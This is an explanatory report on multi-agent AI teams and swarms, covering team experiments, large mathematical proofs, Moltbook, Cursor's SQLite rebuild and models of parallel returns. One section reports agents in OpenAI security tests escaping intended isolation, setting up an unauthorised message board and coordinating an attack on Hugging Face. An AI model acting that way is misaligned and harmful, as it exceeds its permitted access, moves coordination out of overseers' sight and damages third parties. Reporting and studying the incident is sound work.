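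Another task was to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents working together for 96 hours got it down to 1,957 bytes. The best of four independent agents reached 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution was 2,461. The team was behind for the first hour. Then one agent found a design that reuses a single set of filters nine times, and the other three adopted it within ten minutes. Later, the same agent took its current version, which had fallen behind the team's best, and combined it with another agent's smaller scoring layer. The result beat both.

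Park and colleagues explain the gain with a simple model. Suppose a task has two stages. Agent A would need one hour for the first stage and nine for the second, while agent B would need nine and then one. Working separately, each takes ten hours. If they share each solution as soon as a verifier confirms it, A completes the first stage in one hour, B completes the second an hour later, and they finish in two. In general, if X_ij is the time that agent i needs for stage j, then

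- working separately, the time to the first finished result is the smallest of the agents' totals, min_i (X_i1 + X_i2 + … + X_im);
- sharing progress, it is the total of the smallest times, min_i X_i1 + min_i X_i2 + … + min_i X_im.

Agents that work separately can never be more likely to finish a task in a given time than the same number of agents that share progress, and they can be much less likely to. Suppose a task has twenty stages, each of which takes one agent an hour on average, and an agent is equally likely to finish a stage at any moment, however long it has already worked on it. Five agents that share progress are almost certain to finish the task within ten hours, but if they work separately, the chance that any of them finishes in that time is less than 2%.

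In this model, however, one agent with fifty hours is exactly as likely to finish as a team of five with ten hours. Sharing only gives the team an advantage over five agents who each search for ten hours from scratch. If real teams outperform a single agent that has the same total time, the cause must be something the model leaves out.

The most likely cause is that real agents get stuck. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let agents work on a machine-learning task for six hours and twelve hours. Doubling the time raised the average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents that shared notes for six hours used the same total agent time as one agent working for twelve, but they raised the average by 5.4 points.

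### The game that only a team finished

LP85, a game in ARC-AGI-3, is the clearest case of a team doing what a single agent could not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never finished it in 64 attempts alone, while teams of five finished it in 65% of their 20 attempts. When Park and colleagues gave a single agent as many moves as the whole team had, its success rate peaked at 10% across the game's levels. But the team's advantage depended on a large allowance of moves. When the five agents had to share one agent's normal allowance, no team got past the first level, and the single agent did better.

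A lone agent might still be able to succeed, despite the 64 failures. If its chance were 4.6% per attempt, 64 failures in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. At that rate, at least one of about 22 independent agents would finish the game as often as the team of five did. The team would then be using much less computing to get a result that a single agent could sometimes get alone.

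A packing task gives stronger evidence that teams can outperform single agents. The agents had to write a program that fits irregular tiles into the smallest possible rectangle. The best of 20 three-agent teams scored 0.945 within three hours, while the best of 12 single agents running the same model scored 0.891 with up to 72 hours each. The single agents had up to 864 agent-hours in total, compared with 180 for the teams, so extra time was not enough for them to match the best team. Luck played some part, because the better of two four-agent teams that had up to 72 hours reached only 0.910.

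These results don't show whether the single agents got stuck because they were alone or because of how they worked. A decisive test would compare the team with one agent that regularly cleared its context window, read a log of its own scored attempts and then had to start on a different approach. Such an agent would work much like a team taking turns on one machine. So a stuck agent may need fresh starts and a good record of past attempts, and a team is one way to provide them.

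A single agent running a better model can also replace a team. Park and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 partly because it does badly on these games, and they note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed at them easily. LP85 was too hard for one copy of Sonnet 4.6, but that doesn't mean that solving it requires a team.

### Ten small teams or one large one

Wang and colleagues tested whether sharing among 100 agents would work even better than sharing among five. They used a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 12 long tasks, including formal proofs and code for graphics chips. The 100 agents ran for 12 hours each, either independently, in ten separate teams of ten, or, on four of the tasks, as one team of 100. A verifier then kept the best result.

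Ten teams of ten beat the independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and did 27% better on average across all 12. They also beat the single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the two were compared. On two of those four tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents that never communicated.

The explanation is statistical. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of N results is about the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the multiple grows slowly with N, from 1.54 for ten results to 2.51 for a hundred. On the task of classifying the nodes of a graph, single agents scored 52.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 ≈ 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0, with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 ≈ 92. The teams' measured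 advantage was somewhat larger than these estimates imply. One big team gets only one attempt, so it would need a much higher average to compete, and the big teams did not have one. Wang and colleagues point to the tendency of large groups, human or artificial, to settle on one solution and stop exploring.

They also found that adding a manager to assign the work made teams perform worse, whereas Kim and colleagues found that a coordinator often helped. The verifier probably explains the difference. When agents can score every attempt automatically, they don't need a manager to judge whose work is good, and assigning tasks only narrows the search.

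Larger groups may still be useful for speed. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company's report on how it tested the model, reports that the biggest improvement came from going from one agent to 10. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. This is evidence against needing 100 agents, but it does not show whether one agent could have caught up with 10.

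### Which tasks reward a team

Good feedback during a task is the best-supported predictor that agents will gain from sharing their work. When Park and colleagues tried pairs of agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a newer version of the command-line tasks, the pairs solved 60.7%. Two agents working independently solved 62.4%, counting the better of their two answers, and a single agent solved 52.5%. The official grader runs only after the agents have finished, and the tests they can run earlier are often incomplete. On a mailing-list task, the available test checks that people can subscribe but not that announcements arrive or that people can unsubscribe. An agent could therefore pass a half-working solution to its partner with apparent proof that it works. The experiment was small, and the independent agents had the advantage of submitting two answers. But many problems that would matter to a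 superintelligence, such as choosing a good economic policy, also lack a quick and reliable score.

It also matters how much the parts of a task depend on each other. *Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) studies teams in which each agent controls one part of a shared solution. In one experiment, three agents planned routes for robots that shared a floor. When the agents learned which of their routes collided with the others', they found collision-free plans in every run, and these plans were better than those of a single agent controlling all the robots. Without that information, the same team rarely avoided collisions. On a larger version, a team of six searched about twice as fast as the single agent, but typically at a higher total cost.

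Their guarantee that such teams make progress fails if only a simultaneous change to several parts would help. Suppose two parts of a program exchange data in an outdated format. Changing either part alone breaks the program, so two agents that each control one part are stuck, while an agent that controls both can change them together. Such dependencies may explain why agents that program well alone can do worse in teams. In *AsynCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build software together, the models Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4 each passed 93.6% of tests when working alone. In the best of four team arrangements, they passed 86.7% and 89.9% respectively.

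Teams are more useful for coding when there is a lot to find out first. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza et al., 2026) used ProgramBench, where agents must rebuild a program from its documentation and a running copy, without seeing its code. Teams of GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than single agents but cost three to seven times as much. Most teams also took longer, about 3.5 times as long or more if the lead agent waited for its helpers and 1.4 to 3.1 times as long if it kept working. Because the budgets were unequal, a single agent with several times the money might have matched the teams' scores.

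A lead agent that used helpers only for planning, and wrote and tested the code itself, did as well as one that used helpers throughout, at half the cost. The planning helpers could examine different features of the hidden program at the same time. Much cheaper models could do this planning, but using cheap models to write code lowered the score. Adding more than four code-writing helpers brought little benefit, because they split the program into more files that the lead agent had to combine. On another benchmark, where the agents received an outline of the code at the start, helpers were most useful for writing the code.

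Customer service has almost none of the features that favour a team. Each task is a single conversation in which each step depends on the last, and no score is available until the end. Yang and Shi compared a single agent with a team in which one agent talked to the customer, another operated the database and a third advised on company policy. Over about 7,950 simulated conversations, the team did worse in 12 of 13 valid combinations of model and service and tied in the other. In their main analysis, the team trailed by an average of 28 percentage points. Without a spending limit, it at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

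Poor design caused part of this failure. The agent that planned the work never saw the technical descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the changes exactly as ordered. Yang and Shi had planned to fix such a problem and rerun the experiment, but they report the team as they first built it. Their result is a warning about dividing a conversation among agents, but a better-designed team might have lost by much less.

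### Agents trained to cooperate

Most of these teams consisted of models trained mainly to work alone, which could explain some of the failures. Understanding AI reports that the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown described earlier reasoning models as easily distracted by messages from other agents. OpenAI now trains some of its models in groups that share an objective and have tools for sending messages.

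Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, provide the most direct test of whether such training makes a difference. They trained one model with 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to play every role in a small company: a chief executive and up to eight specialists. All the agents in a run received credit for the company's total result, regardless of what each had contributed. A time limit rewarded them for working in parallel. During training, the share of runs in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40% to 67%.

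The training made a difference. The full company scored higher than the same model working alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and by an average of 3.6 percentage points across all 16. On a set of hard mathematical proofs, the company scored 39.0% and the model alone scored 23.8%. Zarov and colleagues then put two models without this training, one of them from the same base model, into the same company structure. Each did worse there than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. So the losses that other researchers found in teams of ordinary models are poor evidence about teams trained to cooperate.

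In the equal-budget test, the single agent could write as many tokens as the whole company, and it recovered about four fifths of the gain. Eight independent attempts, with a selector to choose among them, also did about as well on average. The company's main advantage was that it needed only about a third of the single agent's estimated running time. The company did not help on coding benchmarks.

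This comparison may be slightly unfair to single agents, because the model had trained as a member of a company and not for long work alone. It may also underrate teams, since the model is well short of the best available and the method is new. A fairer experiment would train two copies of a strong model with equal compute, one for teamwork and the other for long solitary work with fresh starts and good notes. If the team still solved problems that the solitary agent could not, even on several times the team's budget, that would be much better evidence than LP85 that teams are needed.

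## What the largest groups of agents have done

The controlled experiments on agent teams used at most 100 agents at a time. People have run much larger groups, but mostly to get a result, and they did not repeat the job with fewer agents to see whether the number mattered.

### Ten thousand agents and one theorem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow. For about ninety years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow could break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for a solution. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of its agents had proved that such a breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force drives the fluid.

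OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other, read a stored copy of the internet and run code. Staff asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (a fluid's internal friction), and found a breakdown there.

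Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached the result about 88 hours after the first agents started.

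That is at most 880,000 hours of agent work, and probably less, because many of the agents seem to have joined only after the Euler result. The agents working on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens and 2.7 million messages, or about 48,000 tokens per message. They must have spent nearly all their effort reasoning and calculating rather than talking to each other.

People also did some of the coordinating. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Staff decided which problem looked most promising and when the groups should share ideas, so the 10,000 agents did not find the proof on their own.

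The theorem is probably correct, though mathematicians have not finished checking the 166-page paper. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step. Somebody still has to confirm that the statement proved in Lean matches the official problem. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), nobody outside OpenAI had announced doing so by 20 September. Mathematicians believed the proof but had learned very little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

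In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that OpenAI's Lean proof differs from its written proof. For one estimate, the written proof claims that four extra derivatives of a function are enough, while the Lean code proves a weaker version that needs five. A model that puts a proof into Lean can silently repair or replace it. When Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true statement about a cubic polynomial, it returned a correct proof in Lean. They claim that the Lean code does not show OpenAI's paper to be right, but they do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

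### How much of the credit belongs to the swarm

Noam Brown, the public face of OpenAI's work on groups of agents, gives most of the credit to the model. Understanding AI quotes him saying he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent". He also said he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI has not tested this because running thousands of agents is expensive. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives said the solution cost millions of dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost a customer $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices.

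Brown's opinion is somewhat more credible because he is playing down his own field. It also fits OpenAI's account, in which a sudden improvement in the model's test results was one reason for starting the project. But his 10% figure comes from a remark in an interview, and a method can be necessary even if it deserves little of the credit.

A run with 1,000 agents would cost about a tenth as much over the same 88 hours. If the smaller group had to do all 880,000 hours of work, it would need about 37 days, an acceptable wait for a problem that had been open for ninety years. But one run of each size would prove little, since either group might find the right idea early by chance. OpenAI could learn more by repeating the Euler problem many times with one, ten and 100 agents, provided the agents could not look up the answer.

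### Mathematics with fewer agents

Much smaller groups have also produced important mathematics. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Claude did not prove it then, but it proved that more than 66% of those zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of about 42%.

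Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about sixty other agents and wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics. The Navier–Stokes work used roughly 4,000 times as many tokens. Human mathematicians then condensed the argument, and reviewers checked it for gaps.

OpenAI's later results are a closer comparison because they came from the same model as the Navier–Stokes proof. In October 2026 the company released 706 of them at once, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that they include solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, and that the average budget was three hours of "Pro-level" computing per question.

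Pro is an OpenAI setting that uses extra computing on a single question. Earlier Pro models followed several lines of reasoning in parallel, so three hours at this level may involve more than one agent. Even if 100 agents worked at once, each question would have taken 300 hours of agent work, about 1/3,000 of the upper estimate for Navier–Stokes.

The October release supports Brown's view that the model mattered most. It doesn't show that a three-hour attempt could have solved Navier–Stokes, because the problems solved on a small budget were presumably the easier ones for this model. The release also didn't include solutions to about 410 of the top 500 problems. If thousands of agents working together solved many of those, and small groups given weeks or months did not, that would be evidence that adding agents can do more than save time.

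The latest results come from a mathematician working closely with an AI model. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which the flow breaks down without an outside force. Alpöge also announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. By his account, reported in the Hindustan Times article *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he chose the approach, and Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps.

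Independent mathematicians have used several programs to check all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof. But in the week after the announcement, nobody outside the two teams had reported confirming that either formal statement matches the real problem, and the Navier–Stokes paper depends on a numerical certificate that had not yet been released. If both results hold, a person who picks a good approach may make much of the agents' searching unnecessary. But the press reports do not say how many copies of Claude were involved, and a proof of 17 million lines could well have come from a large group.

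### Two million agents with no common task

One of the largest populations of AI agents is on Moltbook, a social network where more than two million agents post, comment and vote. They have no common task, so they are not a swarm, and this makes Moltbook a good place to test whether large numbers are enough by themselves.

*Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) investigated this by adding its own agents to Moltbook, disguised as ordinary members, to post problems with known answers. The hardest were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7% correctly on its own, and GPT-5.2 answered 7.0%. On Moltbook, only four of the questions (0.19%) received a correct answer, mainly because 98.4% of the posts received no comments. Of the 35 questions that did receive comments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone answered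 seven correctly and GPT-5.2 alone answered five, compared with the four answered on Moltbook.

They then made the tasks much easier. In one test, they posted 103 school arithmetic problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments, so that an agent had to combine what several others had written. Ordinary members ignored 93 of the problems. When they tried to solve one, they were right 11 times out of 12. In another test, an agent only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one in the sequence. Thirty-five of the 50 threads received no reply, and only six of the 17 comments in the others gave the right number.

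So the agents could usually do the arithmetic but seldom took part. Elsewhere on the site, even popular posts rarely led to more than one round of replies. The comparison with single models is harsh, since the researchers asked those models directly, while Moltbook's members could ignore a post. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that superintelligence will emerge just because enough agents can talk to each other. The test didn't show what two million agents could do if they all worked toward one goal.

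### How 1,200 agents organised themselves

A much smaller group of agents did organise itself in July 2026. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated during security tests, but some of them turned a service they could reach into an unauthorised message board. METR, which investigated independently, counted about 1,200 agents on the board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Understanding AI, they formed teams and divided up the work without instructions, and called themselves a "collective" or a "swarm". Gusev and Bernal Neira describe this as days of sustained, coordinated work by agents acting on their own.

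These agents had two advantages over the members of Moltbook. They were all working on security tests, so one agent's discovery was more likely to be useful to another. OpenAI's group training had probably also taught them to cooperate, though they worked out this division of labour themselves.

The figure of 1,200 is how many agents happened to use the board, not how many the job required, and about 500 of them did not join the attack. No one tested how far ten agents, or one, would have got. The incident is better evidence about organisation than about how many agents such an attack needs, because it suggests that a developer who wanted a large swarm might not have to plan its structure in detail.

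### The same program from two swarms

Cursor, which makes programming software, has compared two ways of organising a swarm of agents. Both swarms had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. The agents received the 835-page manual but no source code, tests or internet access. Cursor then scored their programs with a test suite of millions of database queries.

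In the new swarm, planner agents break the goal into smaller and smaller tasks, and worker agents carry them out. Only the workers write code, and they do no planning. Cursor reasons that a lone agent drifts off course during a long job because it has to keep track of both the overall goal and the details of its current task. Dividing the roles gives each agent less to keep track of.

The old swarm spent much of its effort undoing its own work. When two agents make incompatible changes to the same part of a program, they create a merge conflict, which somebody has to resolve before both changes can go in. With the model Grok 4.5, the old swarm saved 68,000 changes in two hours, about 70 times as many as the new one, and accumulated more than 70,000 conflicts. In a single file, 1,173 agents produced 7,771 of them. The new swarm had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in total, with 47 in the file that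 had the most.

Some of the waste came from what Cursor calls "split-brain design", in which two planners unknowingly build the same thing in different places. The old swarm ended up with three separate packages for SQL, the language of database queries. Cursor dealt with these problems in several ways:

- Planners record their decisions in shared design documents, and the code links back to the decision it depends on.
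- A neutral agent resolves merge conflicts.
- Workers report files that have grown too large, and another agent splits them up.
- An agent may change code outside its own area if its task requires it.
- Every new agent starts by reading a short guide in which earlier agents noted surprising discoveries.

After four hours, the old swarm's programs passed between 11% and 77% of the tests, depending on the models used, and the new swarm's passed between 73% and 85%. All four versions of the new swarm later reached 100%. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the planner, the old swarm reached 97% but needed 19,013 lines of code, about four times as many as the new swarm used to pass every test.

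This is the best evidence from a large group that organisation matters, because the task stayed the same while the way of working changed. But Cursor changed many things at once, so it is unclear from this comparison which change helped most. Cursor also sells tools for running fleets of agents, so it has an interest in good results.

Cursor did not compare either swarm with a single agent. Its "solo" runs used many copies of one model, which filled every role. SQLite is also a finished program whose source code is public, and the models had very probably seen that code in training. Rebuilding it is a much better-defined job than designing something new. Another large job needed far fewer agents. 64 copies of an early version of Claude Fable 5 did most of the work of rewriting Bun, a tool for programmers, and produced more than a million lines of code in 11 days.

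### Why the number of agents is a poor guide

A model can learn to organise agents without a human designing the organisation. Zarov and colleagues trained a model to run a small company of agents. Over the course of training, the share of opening plans that split a project into components for different agents to build fell from 71% to 36%, while the share that separated building, testing and reviewing rose from 22% to 49%. In software projects, the share of specialists hired to lead others rose from about 1% to 11%. These companies had at most nine agents, so it is unclear whether the same training would work for thousands.

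The quality of the agents matters too, but they need not all be equally good. Rebuilding SQLite cost $1,339 when Opus 4.8 did the planning and a cheaper model, Composer 2.5, wrote the code. It cost $5,153 to get a comparable result with Opus 4.8 in every role. Cursor concludes that only a few parts of a large job, such as the main design decisions, need the most capable model.

Samway and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in their smaller coding teams, where cheap models could help with planning but lowered the score when they wrote code. Two differences help reconcile the results. Samway's helpers planned by exploring an unfamiliar program, while Cursor's planners decided how to build one. Composer 2.5 is also cheap but scores about as well on benchmarks as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

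A planner can therefore save or create work for hundreds of other agents, depending on how good its plan is. The number of agents would not have predicted the difference in Cursor's test, where Fable 5 wrote shorter plans than Opus 4.8, but its workers needed far more tokens to finish, and the whole job cost $2,234.

The number of agents needed to solve a problem depends on how capable they are and how well they work together. Ten thousand copies of a slightly weaker model might not have found the Navier–Stokes proof, while a few copies of a much stronger one might have been enough. A claim that superintelligence requires ten thousand or a million agents means little without details of which model they run and how they share their work.

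## How the gains shrink as agents are added

Economists model the speed of a job as growing with N^λ, where N is the number of people working on it at once and λ, the parallelization exponent, measures how well the job suits parallel work. A hundred workers are a hundred times as fast as one if λ is 1, and no faster if λ is 0. Real values usually lie in between, because people working on the same thing duplicate effort and get in each other's way, which economists call "stepping on toes".

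### What extra speed costs

Suppose a job would take one agent 1,000 hours. If λ is 0.5, 100 agents work 100^0.5 = 10 times as fast and finish in 100 hours, but they put in 10,000 hours in total, ten times the labour. If λ is 0.7, they work about 25 times as fast, finish in about 40 hours and put in about 4,000 hours. In general, total labour grows by a factor of N^(1−λ), so larger groups waste a larger share of it. At λ = 0.5, 10,000 agents are 100 times as fast as one agent and use 100 times the labour.

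In autumn 2026, Toby Ord estimated that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol. Jack Clark (2026) describes Ord's reasoning in *Import AI 475*. A swarm of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance, so each member wrote half as many. Because the four write at the same time, they could in theory finish in half the time. A twofold speed-up from four agents means that 4^λ = 2, so λ = 0.5. If the swarm had needed only one and a half times the tokens, λ would have been about 0.7. Ord concludes that using ten times as many agents helps only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens.

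According to Understanding AI, Ord considers his range "very much in line with" economists' estimates for human teams. The comparison is loose because economists usually estimate λ for the research of a whole industry or country, where many people never hear of each other's work, while agents in a swarm can read each other's notes. Ord also counted tokens rather than hours, so his figure leaves out any time agents spend waiting for one another.

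Other experiments suggest that λ varies widely between tasks. Zarov and colleagues' company of up to nine agents took about a third as long as a single agent, which would also make λ about 0.5 if all nine were working. Most of Samway and colleagues' coding teams scored higher than a single agent but took longer, so their λ for speed alone was below zero.

If Ord's range held for the 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes, they were between 100 and 630 times as fast as one agent. A single agent would then have needed between one and six years. Running all 10,000 in turn on one machine would take a century, but that includes all the duplicated work, which a lone agent could skip. A swarm of 1,000 would have needed 12 to 18 days. These figures extrapolate from very small swarms to a very large one, and they assume that the lone agent would not get stuck.

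### Steps that have to wait

Adding agents cannot speed up work in which each step depends on the result of the one before. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described how such work limits the speed-up of a whole job. If a fraction s of the job is strictly sequential and N workers divide the rest perfectly, the speed-up is 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N). As N grows, the speed-up approaches 1/s.

A research project might take one agent 100 hours, ten of them spent on experiments that must be run one after another because each result determines what to try next. If the other 90 hours of work can be split evenly, ten agents finish the project in 19 hours, a hundred in just under 11, and a million in ten hours and a third of a second. Because a tenth of the work is sequential, no number of agents can be more than ten times as fast as one.

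We can't tell from small swarms which of these two rules will apply to large ones. If four agents work twice as fast as one, that fits λ = 0.5, and 10,000 agents would be 100 times as fast as one. It fits Amdahl's law equally well if a third of the work is sequential, in which case 10,000 agents would be less than three times as fast. The extra tokens in Ord's example suggest duplicated effort rather than waiting, but waiting could become the larger problem as a swarm grows.

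The share of a job that must be done in sequence can also change. Mathematicians sometimes assume an unproved step is true and work on what follows from it. Some agents could do the same while others try to prove the step. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats methods of dividing and combining work as a technology that can improve, although today's methods limit how much effort a project can use.

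### Many attempts at one problem

Adding agents can also help without dividing the work. Each agent can attempt the whole problem, and only one has to succeed. If each agent succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N agents succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose an agent solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, so p = 0.001. A hundred agents have about a 10% chance of solving it, and 1,000 agents have a 63% chance. With 5,000 agents, the chance is above 99%, the same as for one agent making 5,000 attempts.

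If p = 0, the formula gives zero for any number of agents, even a billion. In practice it is hard to tell a p of zero from a very small one, as with LP85, the game that a single agent failed to finish in 64 attempts.

Problems that need several ideas can make p extremely small. If a proof needs ten ideas and an agent has a one-in-ten chance of finding each, a complete attempt succeeds once in ten billion tries, so a million independent agents have only a 0.01% chance of finding the proof. But if a verifier can confirm each idea as soon as an agent finds it, and the agents share what they have, each idea takes about ten tries and the whole proof about a hundred. Being able to check partial progress can therefore matter far more than having a million agents instead of a thousand.

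Without a verifier, most of the benefit disappears. A thousand agents produce a thousand answers, perhaps one of them right, and choosing at random brings the chance of success back to 0.1%. Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. If each agent gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote among a thousand agents will almost certainly pick the wrong one.

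An unreliable verifier also limits the gains from adding agents. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If only one answer in a thousand is right, it accepts about ten wrong answers for every right one, so an accepted answer has about a 9% chance of being right. Adding agents produces more right and wrong answers in the same proportion, so the chance stays at about 9%.

When people can evaluate the results, even a few attempts can be useful. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #154* passes on an anecdotal report that the best of eight prompts written by Claude Opus 4.5 was at least as good as the output of specialised software for improving prompts.

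### Copies make the same mistakes

Copies of one model have the same training and tend to overlook the same things, so their attempts are not independent. Suppose an agent still succeeds in one attempt in a thousand on average, but has no chance on half of the problems and a one-in-500 chance on each of the others. A thousand copies would then solve about 43% of the problems instead of 63%, and no number of copies would solve more than half.

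The effect can be stronger when agents pool their judgements, as they often must if there is no verifier. Imagine asking copies of a model to estimate the cost of a bridge, where the typical error of one estimate is £10 million. If the errors were independent, the average of 100 estimates would typically be off by £1 million. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, the average of N estimates is only as good as that of

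N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As N grows, this approaches 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.2, a hundred copies are worth 4.8 independent opinions and a million copies are worth five. The extra 999,900 copies reduce the typical error from £4.56 million to £4.47 million.

Using different models raises the limit. Suppose there are four models, and errors correlate at 0.2 between copies of the same model but only 0.05 between copies of different ones. Many copies of all four would together be worth about 11 independent opinions. This fits Singer and Garzino Demo's case for "epistemically diverse" groups. They object that developers still build and benchmark AI models as individuals, which does little to encourage such diversity.

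Discussion doesn't always help, because agents may repeat what they all know and neglect what only one of them knows. Azhar and Warren (2026), in *Why one AI is better than four #598*, describe an Anthropic experiment in which all four agents had evidence pointing to the wrong decision, but only one or a few had the facts pointing to the right one. After discussion, most model families chose correctly in 17% to 36% of runs, while a single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time. Claude Mythos 5 was right in about 85% of runs, so newer models may be less prone to this problem.

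### Naam's argument about hard problems

The futurist Ramez Naam argued in October 2026 that adding agents brings very poor returns on the problems that matter most for superintelligence. He distinguishes speed, which means solving the same problems sooner, from intelligence, by which he means solving harder ones. He accepts that more agents bring speed. To describe what they do for intelligence, he sets out a ladder of possible returns:

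- Superlinear: doubling the number of agents more than doubles the result.
- Linear: doubling the agents doubles the result.
- Power law with an exponent below 1: doubling the result takes four times as many agents at an exponent of 0.5, 32 times as many at 0.2 and 1,024 times as many at 0.1.
- Logarithmic: each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount, such as five points on a test.
- Sub-logarithmic: each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, and the gains may stop altogether.

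Naam complains that people who predict an intelligence explosion assume returns near the top of the range. In an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 1.4. Under Ord's range, doubling the labour would make progress only 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.

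Naam thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams puts the gains on hard problems at one of the two lowest levels. If each doubling of software efficiency took a fixed percentage more research than the last, logarithmic returns would be too weak to sustain recursive self-improvement. The research needed for each doubling of efficiency would grow exponentially, while each doubling of the number of agents would add only a fixed amount of research.

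Another of his figures comes from OpenAI, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold, which implies a power-law exponent of about 0.1. But this is weak evidence about swarms, because many of the extra tokens may have gone into longer reasoning or into work other than experiments. A shortage of chips could also have limited the number of experiments, however many agents were ready to run them.

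Naam finds it "hard to see" even billions of copies of today's models making repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless agents become much better at dividing the work. He expects self-improvement to need such breakthroughs before it can sustain itself. He admits that the data are thin and the returns may change. He plans to test his predictions against data Anthropic recently released.

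### From a hundred agents to a billion

Naam compares the curves at 100 agents and then extends them to a billion. Naam defines one unit as each curve's gain from one agent to ten. The table gives the resulting gains over a single agent.

| Returns | Gain at 100 agents | Gain at one billion agents |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 11 units | 111 million units |
| Power law, exponent 0.7 | 6 units | about 500,000 units |
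| Power law, exponent 0.5 | 4.2 units | about 15,000 units |
| Logarithmic | 2 units | 9 units |

The top and bottom curves differ by a factor of less than six at 100 agents, but by more than ten million at a billion. With only a few noisy experiments at 100 agents, researchers could easily confuse an exponent of 0.5 with logarithmic returns, which would change the prediction for a billion agents by a factor of more than a thousand. The optimistic models are uncertain for the same reason, since nobody has measured linear returns at a billion agents either.

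The shape of a curve also depends on the test's mix of easy and hard problems. Suppose a test has 600 problems: 100 that an agent solves once in ten attempts, 100 that it solves once in a hundred, and so on down to once in a million. Each tenfold increase in agents would let them solve roughly another 100 problems, so the score would rise logarithmically. Beyond a few million agents, the score would stop rising because they would have solved all the problems. A few extra points may also matter a great deal if they come from problems that nobody had solved before.

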